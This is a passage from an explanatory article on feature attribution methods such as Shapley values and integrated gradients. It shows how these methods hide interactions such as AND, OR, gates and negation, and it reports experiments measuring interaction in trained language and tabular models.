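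Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, tested global scores on an XOR classifier. They generated 10,000 examples from two independent fair coin flips and trained XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence. Neither feature alone is statistically related to the output, so measures that consider one feature at a time gave both of them 0. SHAP gave each feature an importance of 3.19. XGBoost's own importance measure gave almost all the credit to one feature, although the classifier made no errors on its validation data.

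Some workflows still use signed averages. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) simulates researchers who fit a model many times with different settings and data splits, average the signed explanations, and report the features with the largest averages. A feature whose attribution changes sign between fits can drop out of the list because its positive and negative values cancel. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this, just as it prevents cancellation across predictions.

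Taking the absolute value of a score cannot undo cancellation within a single prediction, because the score is already an average of signed effects. In the occupancy example, the absolute value of light's score is still only 0.04, whereas averaging the sizes of the two changes gives (0.16 + 0.24)/2 = 0.20. For XOR at (1,1) with the reference (0,0), each feature's Shapley value is 0, but the average size of its contributions is 1. The derivative 1 − 2t has an average size of 1/2 along the path, although its signed average is 0.

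These average sizes do not satisfy completeness. In the XOR example, they sum to 2 even though the output does not change. They measure how strongly the model responds to each feature, rather than dividing a change in output among the features. Someone who wants to know whether a model uses gender at all needs a measure of this kind.

### When a zero means no effect

According to Raskutti and colleagues, a feature without any effect always scores zero, but a zero score can also come from effects that cancel each other out. They do not claim that cancellation is common in practice, and they know of no general condition in the literature on causal Shapley values that rules it out.

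One such condition is that all of a feature's contributions have the same sign, because they can then average to zero only if each is zero. This holds with a single reference when the output never falls as the feature rises, whatever values the other features take. For example, a lender might design a credit model so that a higher income never lowers the score. If income then has a Shapley value of zero, switching it between its reference value and its actual value doesn't change the score in any of the combinations that the Shapley value uses.

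The condition is not enough when scores are averaged over background data, because the background usually contains values both above and below the actual one. In the model f = x₁, x₁ gets a score of 0 for an applicant whose value equals the background average, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

Raskutti and colleagues point to the best predictive accuracy achievable with the features in S as an alternative value function that avoids negative contributions. An extra feature cannot reduce this accuracy, since a predictor can ignore it. A Shapley value of zero then means that the feature adds nothing to any set. But the score measures a feature's usefulness for prediction across a whole population, so a rejected applicant cannot use it to find out whether gender affected the decision.

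## Conditional rules: AND, OR, negation and gates

Many decisions follow conditional rules. Suppose a lender's model checks for two warning signs, high debts (x₁ = 1) and a missed payment (x₂ = 1), and outputs 1 to reject an application and 0 to accept it. Under an AND rule, the model rejects only applicants with both signs, while under an OR rule it rejects anyone with at least one. An applicant with both signs is rejected under either rule but needs different advice under each. Paying off the debts is enough to get a loan under AND, but under OR the applicant has to fix both problems.

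AND can be written as x₁x₂ and OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. At (1,1) with the reference (0,0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. For AND, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each feature 1/2. OR has main effects of 1 and an interaction term of −1, so each feature's Shapley value is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

Integrated gradients gives the same scores for OR as for AND. At the point (t,t) on the straight line, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − t for OR and t for AND. The debts have the most effect near the start of the line under OR and near the end under AND, but both derivatives average 1/2 over the whole line.

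A third model, (x₁ + x₂)/2, also has two scores of 1/2. In this model each warning sign independently adds half of the rejection, which is what someone who sees those scores might well conclude. The table compares the three models under five methods.

| Method | AND | OR | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
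| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Adding one feature alone | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

With two features, a leave-one-out score measures one feature's effect while the other is present, and adding the feature alone measures its effect while the other is absent. The Shapley value averages these two effects, which are 1 and 0 for AND and 0 and 1 for OR, so it is 0.5 for both rules.

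Gradient times input multiplies the derivative at the actual input by the feature's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), who introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that this method implicitly uses a reference of zero. Gradient times input matches leave-one-out here because each model is linear in each feature separately. For x₁²x₂ at (1,1), it would give x₁ a score of 2, although resetting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 1.

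The last three methods in the table can tell AND from OR because they do not divide the interaction term between the features, which is also why they violate completeness. A leave-one-out score includes the whole of every interaction term that contains the feature, so the sum of the scores counts a pair's term twice and a triple's term three times. The output changes by 1 for both AND and OR, but the leave-one-out scores add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR. Adding each feature alone leaves out the interaction terms, so those scores add up to 0 for AND and 2 for OR.

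### Necessary and sufficient features

These differences correspond to the old distinction in philosophy and law between necessary and sufficient conditions. With a single reference, a feature is sufficient for an outcome if adding it alone produces the outcome, and necessary if resetting it alone removes the outcome. Each warning sign is necessary but not sufficient for the rejection in the AND model, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR model.

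*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) turns both ideas into probabilities over a chosen set of inputs. A feature's probability of sufficiency is the share of inputs with the feature that have the outcome, and its probability of necessity is the share of inputs with the outcome that have the feature. If the four combinations of warning signs are equally common, each sign in the AND model has a sufficiency of 1/2 and a necessity of 1. In the OR model, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 2/3, because each sign appears in two of the three combinations that lead to rejection.

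Watson and colleagues also prove that, for a yes-or-no outcome, the value function v(S) is a probability of sufficiency. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which adding a feature to a set of other features raises that probability. They prefer to list the smallest sufficient sets instead of averaging over all sets. The list contains only {1,2} for AND, and both {1} and {2} for OR, so the applicant can tell from the list, but not from the scores, which rule the model follows. However, finding the sets requires a search, which they describe as feasible for moderate numbers of features.

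Measuring each feature's effect once with the others present and once with them absent is not always enough to show how the features combine. Suppose a model rejects applicants who have at least two of three warning signs. For an applicant with all three, no single sign is necessary or sufficient for rejection, so leave-one-out scores and the effects of adding one sign alone are all zero. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, the same as for a three-way AND or a three-way OR. The smallest sets of signs sufficient for rejection are the three pairs.

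Background data can separate AND from OR. If absent features take values from the four equally common combinations, the average output is 1/4 for AND and 3/4 for OR, so the Shapley values at (1,1) are 3/8 each for AND and 1/8 each for OR. But these scores differ only because the total being divided, the output minus the average, differs. A model whose rejection probability is 2/3 + x₁x₂/3 also has an average of 3/4 and an output of 1 at (1,1), so its scores are also 1/8 each. In that model, the probability rises above 2/3 only if both signs are present, whereas in the OR model one sign is enough for certain rejection.

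*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) tested common explanation methods and found that many do not reliably identify either sufficient or necessary features. It also argues that sufficient and necessary sets are each incomplete alone and complement each other.

### AND and OR in trained networks

Neural networks can represent OR by saturating: the output stops rising once there is enough evidence. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network equivalent to min(1, x₁ + x₂). At (1,1), resetting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, and both derivatives are zero. They regard the zero scores as a failure, since the two inputs together raise the output. DeepLIFT, which works with differences from the reference, gives each input 1/2. For the loan applicant, though, the zeros correctly show that fixing one problem would not help.

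Saturation also occurs in language. *Explaining Explanations* fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model rated "a bad movie" negative with 99.81% confidence and "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" negative with 99.84% confidence. The three extra adjectives hardly changed the output, so a method that satisfies completeness has to spread almost the same total attribution over four adjectives instead of one. Each adjective then looks weaker than it would alone, although "bad" is enough for a confident prediction.

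Shrikumar and colleagues also tested an AND in a trained network. They generated DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs, short patterns that particular proteins bind to. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences with motifs for both the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both kinds of motif, a quarter had only GATA1 motifs, a quarter had only TAL1 motifs, and the rest had neither.

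In some sequences with both motifs, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the simplest version of DeepLIFT gave a strong TAL1 motif a score of zero or less, even though the task required that motif. Applying RevealCancel, another version of DeepLIFT, to the network's fully connected layer corrected this. Inside each unit, RevealCancel averages the effects of the positive and negative inputs over both orders in which they can be added, as the Shapley value does.

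RevealCancel helps find both features in an AND, but its scores don't identify the rule that combines them. At (1,1), it gives each feature a score of 1/2 for both the AND-like function min(x₁, x₂) and the OR-like function min(1, x₁ + x₂).

### A gate between two features

Suppose another lender's model outputs 1 to approve a loan and uses customer status (x₁) as a gate, to select which of two other features matters. For existing customers (x₁ = 1), it uses only their repayment record (x₂). For new customers (x₁ = 0), it uses only their income (x₃). With 1 for a good record or a high income, the rule "if x₁ then x₂, else x₃" has the formula

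f = x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)x₃.

Consider an existing customer with a good record and a high income, the input (1,1,1), and a reference of (0,0,0). The model approves the loan because of the repayment record. Expanding the formula gives x₃ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, so the nonzero interaction terms are

a({3}) = 1, a({1,2}) = 1, a({1,3}) = −1.

Dividing each pair's term equally gives the Shapley values:

- customer status: 1/2 − 1/2 = 0
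- repayment record: 1/2
- income: 1 − 1/2 = 1/2

The six orders confirm this result.

| Order | Contribution of x₁ (status) | Contribution of x₂ (record) | Contribution of x₃ (income) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Customer status scores zero because its contributions of 1 and −1 cancel, as the contributions did for XOR. Becoming an existing customer turns a rejection into an approval if only the good record is present, and an approval into a rejection if only the high income is present.

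Integrated gradients also gives (0, 1/2, 1/2), but its zero for customer status involves no cancellation. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂ − x₃, which is zero everywhere on the line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) because the record and the income are equal there, so switching between them has no effect.

The model ignores the income of every existing customer, so the output would stay at 1 even if this customer's income fell to zero. A reader of these scores would wrongly conclude that customer status plays no part in the model and that this customer's income supported the approval.

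The scores are even more misleading for an existing customer with a poor record and a high income, the input (1,0,1). The model rejects this customer, so the output is 0, the same as at the reference. The repayment record has its reference value, which leaves only two nonzero terms, a({3}) = 1 and a({1,3}) = −1. The Shapley values are therefore −1/2 for customer status, 0 for the record and 1/2 for income. Integrated gradients again gives the same values.

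These scores suggest that being an existing customer counted against the applicant and that the repayment record was irrelevant. The first point is partly right, since a new customer with the same income would get the loan. The second would mislead the applicant, because an existing customer cannot become a new one, and improving the repayment record from 0 to 1 is the only single change the applicant could make that would reverse the decision.

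| Method | Scores at (1,1,1) | Scores at (1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value and integrated gradients | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out and gradient times input | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| Adding one feature alone | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Leave-one-out scores do better on the branch that the model uses. At (1,1,1), they give the record 1 and income 0. They still give the gate 0, because switching to the other branch leads to the same decision. At (1,0,1), the gate gets a nonzero score but the record gets 0, since resetting a feature that already has its reference value changes nothing. The plain derivatives at (1,0,1) are −1 for the gate, 1 for the record and 0 for income, which reveal both the gate and the branch in use. Gradient times input loses the record's derivative by multiplying it by the record's value of 0.

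Adding one feature alone gives all the credit to income at both inputs, because the reference describes a new customer and the model uses income for new customers.

### Negation

A word such as "not" acts like a gate, because its effect depends on the words it applies to. In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) give the example of the review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." Alone, "not" is neither positive nor negative, so a score based on adding only that word should be near zero, even though it is important to the sentence. Chen and colleagues use the example to argue for Shapley values, which also measure the effect of "not" when "heartwarming" is present.

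Per-feature attribution gives "not" some of the credit it deserves, but it does not show what the word does. For the phrase "not bad", the scores may not distinguish a simple sentiment model in which "not" reverses the meaning of "bad" from one that treats "not" as positive and "bad" as neutral.

| Words present | Model that reverses "bad" | Model that adds word scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
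| "not" | 0 | 1 |
| "bad" | −1 | 0 |
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 |

The reversing model has an interaction term of 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. Half of it raises the score of "not" from 0 to 1, and the other half raises the score of "bad" from −1 to 0. The adding model has no interaction, yet it gives the same scores. But if both models output 1 for "good" alone, the reversing model outputs −1 for "not good" and the adding model outputs 2.

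*Explaining Explanations* tests two real models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a small convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. On validation data, DistilBERT was right about 91% of the time and the small network 82%. Both were modest even in 2020, and their mistakes are weak evidence about current systems.

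To see why the models disagreed, the researchers applied integrated gradients to its own scores, which gives an interaction score for each pair of words. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" itself was negative. In the convolutional network, most interactions were negative, including those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". The network's filters covered three or eight words at a time, so a single filter could combine "not" and "bad", but the network had not learned that "not" reverses "bad".

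Single-word scores could have revealed part of this disagreement, for example if "not" raised one model's output and lowered the other's, but they could not have shown whether DistilBERT was reversing "bad" or treating "not" as a positive word. Changing the sentence to "this movie was not good" and checking whether the effect of "not" changes sign would test this directly.

A negative word can receive a positive score. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", again using a version of DistilBERT trained to classify sentiment. Methods that score single words gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails". But when "never" was hidden, the prediction changed from positive to negative, as one would expect for "Her acting fails to impress". In a two-word version of the example, "fails" gets a positive Shapley value whenever its interaction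 with "never" is positive and more than twice as large as its own negative effect. The score is then correct as a share of the output, but readers could easily think it means that the model misunderstands "fails".

Word scores are more useful for finding which words matter than for finding how they combine. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts what type of answer a question requires. The scores highlighted sensible phrases, such as "how many" for questions with numeric answers. They also showed that the network had wrongly learned to associate the name "charles" with yes-or-no questions. But high scores for "how" and "many" do not show whether the network needs both words or would respond to either one.

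Highlighting a whole phrase helps if the reader can work out how its words combine. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) marks the top 10% of tokens, the words or word pieces a language model processes. In a long negative review, its method marked "very little positive". Marking only "positive" would have been misleading. An English speaker knows that "very little" reverses "positive", but the marks are not evidence that the model does.

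### Negation in newer language models

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied open language models released between 2023 and 2025, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They contrasted negation with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", where "Colosseum" and "country" each contribute independently to the answer "Italy". In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", "not" provides no information about the answer until the model combines it with "amphibian".

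One study tested six models on 162 questions in four formats, each with and without a negation, and checked which of two candidate answers each model preferred. The models chose correctly in 92% to 97% of cases without the negation, but in only 45% to 58% with it. One typical error was to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

However, inserting the negation moved the models' preference towards the correct answer in 95% to 98% of cases. Comparing the same prompt with and without "not" in effect gives a leave-one-out score for the word, so this score almost always had the right sign. The models' answers were still wrong about half the time, so a score with the right sign is poor evidence that a model handles negation correctly.

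Zhou and colleagues then examined how Llama and Mistral combine the words internally. A model might first promote all animals and then suppress amphibians, or it might build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes animals such as mammals. They found evidence of both mechanisms, with the second contributing more. In more than 80% of their examples, attention layers in the middle of the network, which move information between word positions, promoted concepts related to the negated phrase. Later layers often overrode this by promoting the answer usually associated with the word after "not". Restricting attention in the later layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%.

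*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found individual directions in three models' internal activations that control whether a sentence is negated, in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. The direction is active on negation words in Gemma-3-4B, on the words in a negated context in Llama-3.1-8B, and on both in Qwen3.5-9B. A list of scores for the input words cannot distinguish these mechanisms, because it divides the output among the words without showing how the model combined them.

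### Which question the scores answer

Defenders of Shapley values and integrated gradients can reply that these methods divide the change in a model's output from the reference, and that nobody should expect the shares to show which branch the model used. Sundararajan and colleagues listed both interactions and "the logic employed by the network" among the things they had not addressed.

This reply is right on its own terms. In the gate example, the output rises from 0 for a new customer with a poor record and a low income to 1 for an existing customer with a good record and a high income. The higher income would have been enough for approval had the applicant remained a new customer, and the better record was enough once the applicant became an existing one. If the question is how much each change contributed on average over the possible orders, it is reasonable to give income half of the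 credit.

The reply does not help someone who uses the scores to answer a different question about the rule itself, such as an applicant who asks what to change or an auditor who asks whether the model uses income for existing customers. Kumar and colleagues observed that no standard procedure turns Shapley values into statements about how a model behaves, so developers rely on their own ideas of what the values mean.

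With a better reference, the same scores can sometimes answer both questions. For the rejected customer at (1,0,1), the lender could use an accepted existing customer, (1,1,1), as the reference. Only the repayment record differs, so it receives the whole change of −1, and the applicant learns what to improve. For the accepted customer at (1,1,1), the reference (1,0,0) gives scores of 0, 1 and 0, which correctly leave out income. Both references work because they have the same customer status as the applicant. The user has to suspect that customer status is a gate to choose them deliberately, and its original score of 0 at (1,1,1) gives no reason to suspect this.

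## What tests on trained models found

AND, XOR and the loan models are formulas written to contain interactions. In practice, the amount of information a list of scores loses depends on how strongly trained models combine their inputs. Researchers can measure this by hiding parts of an input and recording how the output changes.

### Hiding parts of a language model's input

Kang and colleagues measured this on inputs of up to about 2,000 words. They made thousands of copies of each input, replaced roughly half of the words or sentences in each copy with a placeholder, and ran a model on the copies. They then fitted surrogates, formulas that predict the model's output from which parts remain, and tested each surrogate on 10,000 more random copies. Every pattern of present and absent parts was equally likely in the test, so the additive surrogate's R² estimates the share of variance that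 the best possible list of scores can capture.

The rival surrogate came from SPEX, their algorithm for finding interactions. It assumes that only a few interactions are large, and it chooses which parts to hide in a way that lets it locate them without trying every combination. The tests covered three tasks:

- For 160 film reviews, a version of DistilBERT judged whether the review was positive. The features were words.
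- For 100 passages from the DROP dataset, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions that require counting, adding or sorting. The features were again words.
- For 100 questions from HotpotQA, the same Llama model had to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The features were sentences.

In the two question-answering tasks, the value function measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer when part of the text was missing. The table gives average R² for selected input lengths.

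| Task | Features per input | Masked copies per input | R² of additive fit | R² of SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 16,128–21,504 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 31,488–35,328 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 43,008 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
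| DROP | 128–255 words | 31,488–35,328 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 16,128–21,504 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Which parts of the input are present fully determines the output, so any variance the best additive fit misses must come from interactions, whether or not SPEX finds them. Interactions account for about 41% of the variance in the longest reviews, and SPEX recovered 12 percentage points of that. In the shortest DROP passages, they account for about 71%. Sampling error explains little of these shares, because every additive fit used at least 20 masked copies per coefficient.

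A formula with interactions can be short. For the longest reviews, the SPEX surrogate had 82 terms on average. The additive fit had a coefficient for each of more than 1,000 words and still predicted the output less well.

On the shortest inputs, Kang and colleagues could also fit surrogates with all interactions up to a given size. For film reviews of 8 to 15 words, R² rose from 0.84 without interactions to 0.96 with pairs, 0.99 with triples and 1.00 with groups of four. For HotpotQA, it rose from 0.38 to 0.63, 0.77 and 0.84. Pairs account for most of what per-feature scores miss in short reviews. The model's output on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, depends much more on larger groups, so adding pairwise scores to the explanation would still leave a lot out.

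SHAP values did far worse than the additive fit. Their R² was 0.62 for the shortest reviews, below zero for reviews of 32 words or more, and −17 for the longest. A negative R² means predicting the average output every time would have been more accurate. But these figures do not measure how much interaction a model has, because Shapley values must match the output exactly at the full input and at the reference, and the test used inputs about halfway between. For example, the ten-way AND has Shapley values of 0.1 each, which predict an output of about 0.5 when half the features are present, although the true output is 0. Over all 1,024 patterns, these values have an R² of about −280, while the best additive fit has an R² of 0.01.

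These numbers all come from inputs with about half the text missing, which few people would give to a model. Interactions could be weaker or stronger when only a word or two changes. The models are also small, and old by 2026 standards. A larger model might combine sentences more thoroughly, or it might find the answer from whichever sentences remain, which would also be an interaction.

### A puzzle that models misread

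Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a modified trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In the modified version, the trolley is heading away from them, and according to the last sentence, pulling the lever may strain the reader, who has not stretched yet. GPT-4o mini had to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. The correct answer is "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

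SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". This combination is typical of the original puzzle, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to it. The SHAP scores fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with a model in which "trolley" has a negative effect on its own.

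Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got the puzzle right only 11.8% of the time. SHAP gave "pulling" and "lever" the most negative scores and the words around them positive ones. SPEX gave negative values to many words in the last sentence and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting the last sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, so the sentence was hurting the model, although it ought to make the right answer more obvious. This result favours the SPEX account, but it comes from one prompt, and the two accounts differ partly in the values they gave to single words.

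### Where the additive fit stops improving

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 features, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of runs roughly tenfold by fitting boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracting the interactions from the trees.

The tests compared this method with the LASSO, an additive fit that sets weak coefficients to zero. For an input with n features, both methods received between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masked copies.

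| Task | Model | Features per input | Inputs | Masked copies per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | 20 | 4,096–36,864 |
| DROP | Llama | 256–512 words | 50 | 4,096–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | Llama | 64–128 sentences | 50 | 768–7,168 |
| MS-COCO (images with captions) | CLIP-ViT-B/32 | 60–85 image patches and words | 50 | about 710–4,360 |

(The main text of the paper gives the Llama models 8 billion parameters, and its appendix gives them 3 billion.)

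On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX had an R² about 15% to 25% higher than the LASSO, averaged over the tasks. As the number of masked copies grew, the LASSO levelled off while ProxySPEX kept improving. The LASSO fit is additive, so more data can only bring it closer to the best additive fit. The SPEX experiments used the same model for film reviews and put the R² of the best additive fit at 0.62 for reviews of 256 to 511 words, so the LASSO should stop improving at around that value.

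With little data, the additive fit can be the better choice. SPEX matched the LASSO only with the larger numbers of masked copies, because a search for interactions also needs enough data to tell real ones from noise. A low R² for an interaction method therefore does not show that a model is additive.

The same experiments tested whether scores can be used to find the most influential features. For each method, Butler and colleagues hid the features that its surrogate predicted would change the output most. Hiding the features selected with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than hiding those selected with the additive methods. Redundant features, which combine like an OR, can cause such a gap because an additive fit cannot represent the extra effect of hiding them together.

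The ProxySPEX paper found a similar gap inside a model, treating 96 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the features and its accuracy on American history questions as the output. It used 5,000 random combinations of heads to decide which to keep, then tested the reduced model on 111 other questions. The heads that ProxySPEX selected gave higher accuracy than those the LASSO selected, whether the heads came from early, middle or late layers.

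### How often interactions are completely hidden

ProxySPEX relies on the fact that when a group of features interacts strongly, smaller groups of the same features usually do too. This pattern also bears on cancellation. Butler and colleagues tested it by listing the strongest interactions on samples from the film-review and image-caption tasks. On average, more than 80% of the groups left after removing one feature from a listed interaction were also on the list. Nearly every listed interaction could also be built from a single listed feature by adding the others one at a time, with each group along the way on the list.

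An XOR of two features would fail this check, because each feature has an average effect of zero and only the pair would be on the list. Nearly all of the strong interactions in these two tasks therefore included at least one feature with a strong effect of its own. Someone who looked only at the additive coefficients would usually see that this feature mattered, but not what it combined with.

This slightly reduces the concern about complete cancellation, as in the earlier XOR examples. It does not rule out partial cancellation, as with the light level in the occupancy model. It also applies to averages over all patterns (Banzhaf values), which can be far from zero when the Shapley value is close to zero.

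### Interactions in models of tabular data

Several years before these experiments on long texts, Bordt and von Luxburg had measured interactions in models with few enough features to compute every interaction term. Their measure is the average size of the groups in which features act, with larger terms counting for more:

average order = Σ |S| × |a(S)| / Σ |a(S)|,

where both sums also run over many inputs. A model without interactions has an average order of 1. For the earlier example 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₁x₃ at (1,1,1), the three terms have sizes 2, 3 and 1, so the average order is (2 + 3 + 2)/6, or about 1.2.

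Researchers trained four kinds of classifier on four datasets with at most ten features each, covering commuting times, incomes, credit risk and iris flowers. The additive model has no interactions by design, so its average order was 1. Boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers all had more interaction, by amounts that varied widely between models and datasets. The additive model was still fairly competitive in accuracy, though a model with interactions was usually slightly better on the more complex datasets.

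The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive model. A model can therefore contain many interactions that don't improve its accuracy, and its attribution scores still include their effects.

An additive model can fit a rule well even when the rule's average order is high. Take the rule that rejects applicants with at least two of three warning signs. At (1,1,1) with the reference (0,0,0), each pair has a term of 1 and all three together have a term of −2, so the average order is 12/5 = 2.4. The best additive fit to the rule still has an R² of 3/4. R² measures how closely a short list of scores can reproduce the rule's output, where the pair and triple terms partly cancel. The average order measures how complicated the full list of terms is by adding up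 their sizes, so the cancellation does not lower it.

Small samples of background data can also distort the measurement. Bordt and von Luxburg tested their estimates on checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction, but a precise estimate required too many samples to be practical, and small samples produced false lower-order effects.

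Based on such results, Enouen and Liu consider SHAP generally trustworthy on a dataset if an additive model can match a black-box model's accuracy or learn to reproduce its predictions. They cite earlier studies in which models with only single-feature terms, or with single-feature and pair terms, often reached the best performance on tabular data. In computer vision, they report a large gap between additive and black-box models, including in their own experiment on classifying birds.

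Reproducing a model's predictions is the better test in this rule because it gives evidence about the model itself. Matching its accuracy gives evidence about the dataset, and the nearest-neighbour classifier shows that a particular model can still have many interactions. When a good tabular model needs pair terms, single-feature scores still have to split them. Oh's random forests, described earlier, also show that models trained on tabular data don't always behave simply.

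### What a score implies about nearby inputs

These measurements compare scores with outputs on masked inputs, but people often want to know other things, such as whether raising an applicant's income a little would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, examines when scores can answer such questions.

The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. The paper defines linearity to mean that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP with background averages meet both conditions.

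Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output changes as one feature moves within a small range around its actual value. One description might be that the output rises, and the other that it falls. The user sees the scores for one input and applies some rule to choose, possibly with the help of a coin. The rule has two success rates:

- Its specificity is the probability that it accepts the first description when that one is true.
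- Its sensitivity is the probability that it accepts the second description when that one is true.

Both are worst cases over all the models under consideration. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the scores and flips a fair coin reaches this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of 1/2 each. In the worst case, then, using the scores to make the decision is no better than guessing.

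The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score for the feature. This is possible because the method also depends on the model's outputs at the reference, so one can keep the behaviour near the input fixed and change the function elsewhere until the score equals the chosen number. Doing this for both descriptions gives two models with the same score for the feature but different behaviour around the input, so no rule based on that score can tell them apart. The construction needs a reference, or some of the background data, outside the small range, and a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU neural networks do.

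### A curve is enough

A feature's score can differ from its slope without any interaction if the function is curved, as the earlier example x₁² + x₂ + x₃ showed. The two can even have opposite signs. The functions x and 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so both get a score of 1, but at x = 1 their slopes are 1 and −1.

The next table compares this failure with the one an interaction causes. For all three models, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each feature a score of 1 at the input (1,1) with the reference (0,0).

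| Model | Slope in x₁ at the input | Drop in output when x₁ returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₁² + x₂ | −1 | 1 |
| 2x₁x₂ | 2 | 2 |

In the curved model, the score correctly gives the effect of resetting the feature but is wrong about small changes. In the product model, it is wrong about both. The theorem is strong evidence against using scores to predict the effects of small changes. But it would hold even if no model had any interactions, so it does not support critics who cite it as proof that interactions make SHAP fail.

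Such failures can also be common in simple families of models. Take f = ax² − x at the input x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and background data in which x averages 0 and x² averages 3/4. The score is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a lies between 1/2 and 4, which happens 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues state a more general result for axⁿ − x, with a disagreement rate between 25% and 50%. Their published statement requires only that xⁿ average between 1/2 and 1 in the background, but the result also needs a condition on the average of x. With a single reference of 0.8 and n = 2, the published condition holds but the rate is only about 2%, because the score then measures the change over a short stretch of the curve next to the input.

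The paper also proves that the plain derivative avoids the problem for small enough changes, because it ignores the reference and so nothing far from the input can affect it. For larger changes it can still fail, for the same reason that it fails when a function has levelled off.

A worst case over all models may not describe the networks people train. If a user knows more about the model, such as that it is linear, fewer models are possible and the theorem no longer applies.

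### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five datasets were tabular, covering wine origins, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of shellfish. The other three contained images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. For each network, they explained 20 test examples with five methods: SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly noisy copies of the input.

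The researchers tested the methods on two tasks. The first, recourse, was to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. To find the correct answer, they ran the network on 20 copies of the input, with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They interpreted a score above a threshold as "raise". The second task was to detect whether the network is sensitive to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They counted the network as sensitive to a feature if moving it changed the output more than in 80% of a comparison group, and they used the absolute size of the score to predict this. They tried 40 thresholds for each method and compared the rates of correct and false alarms with those of random guessing.

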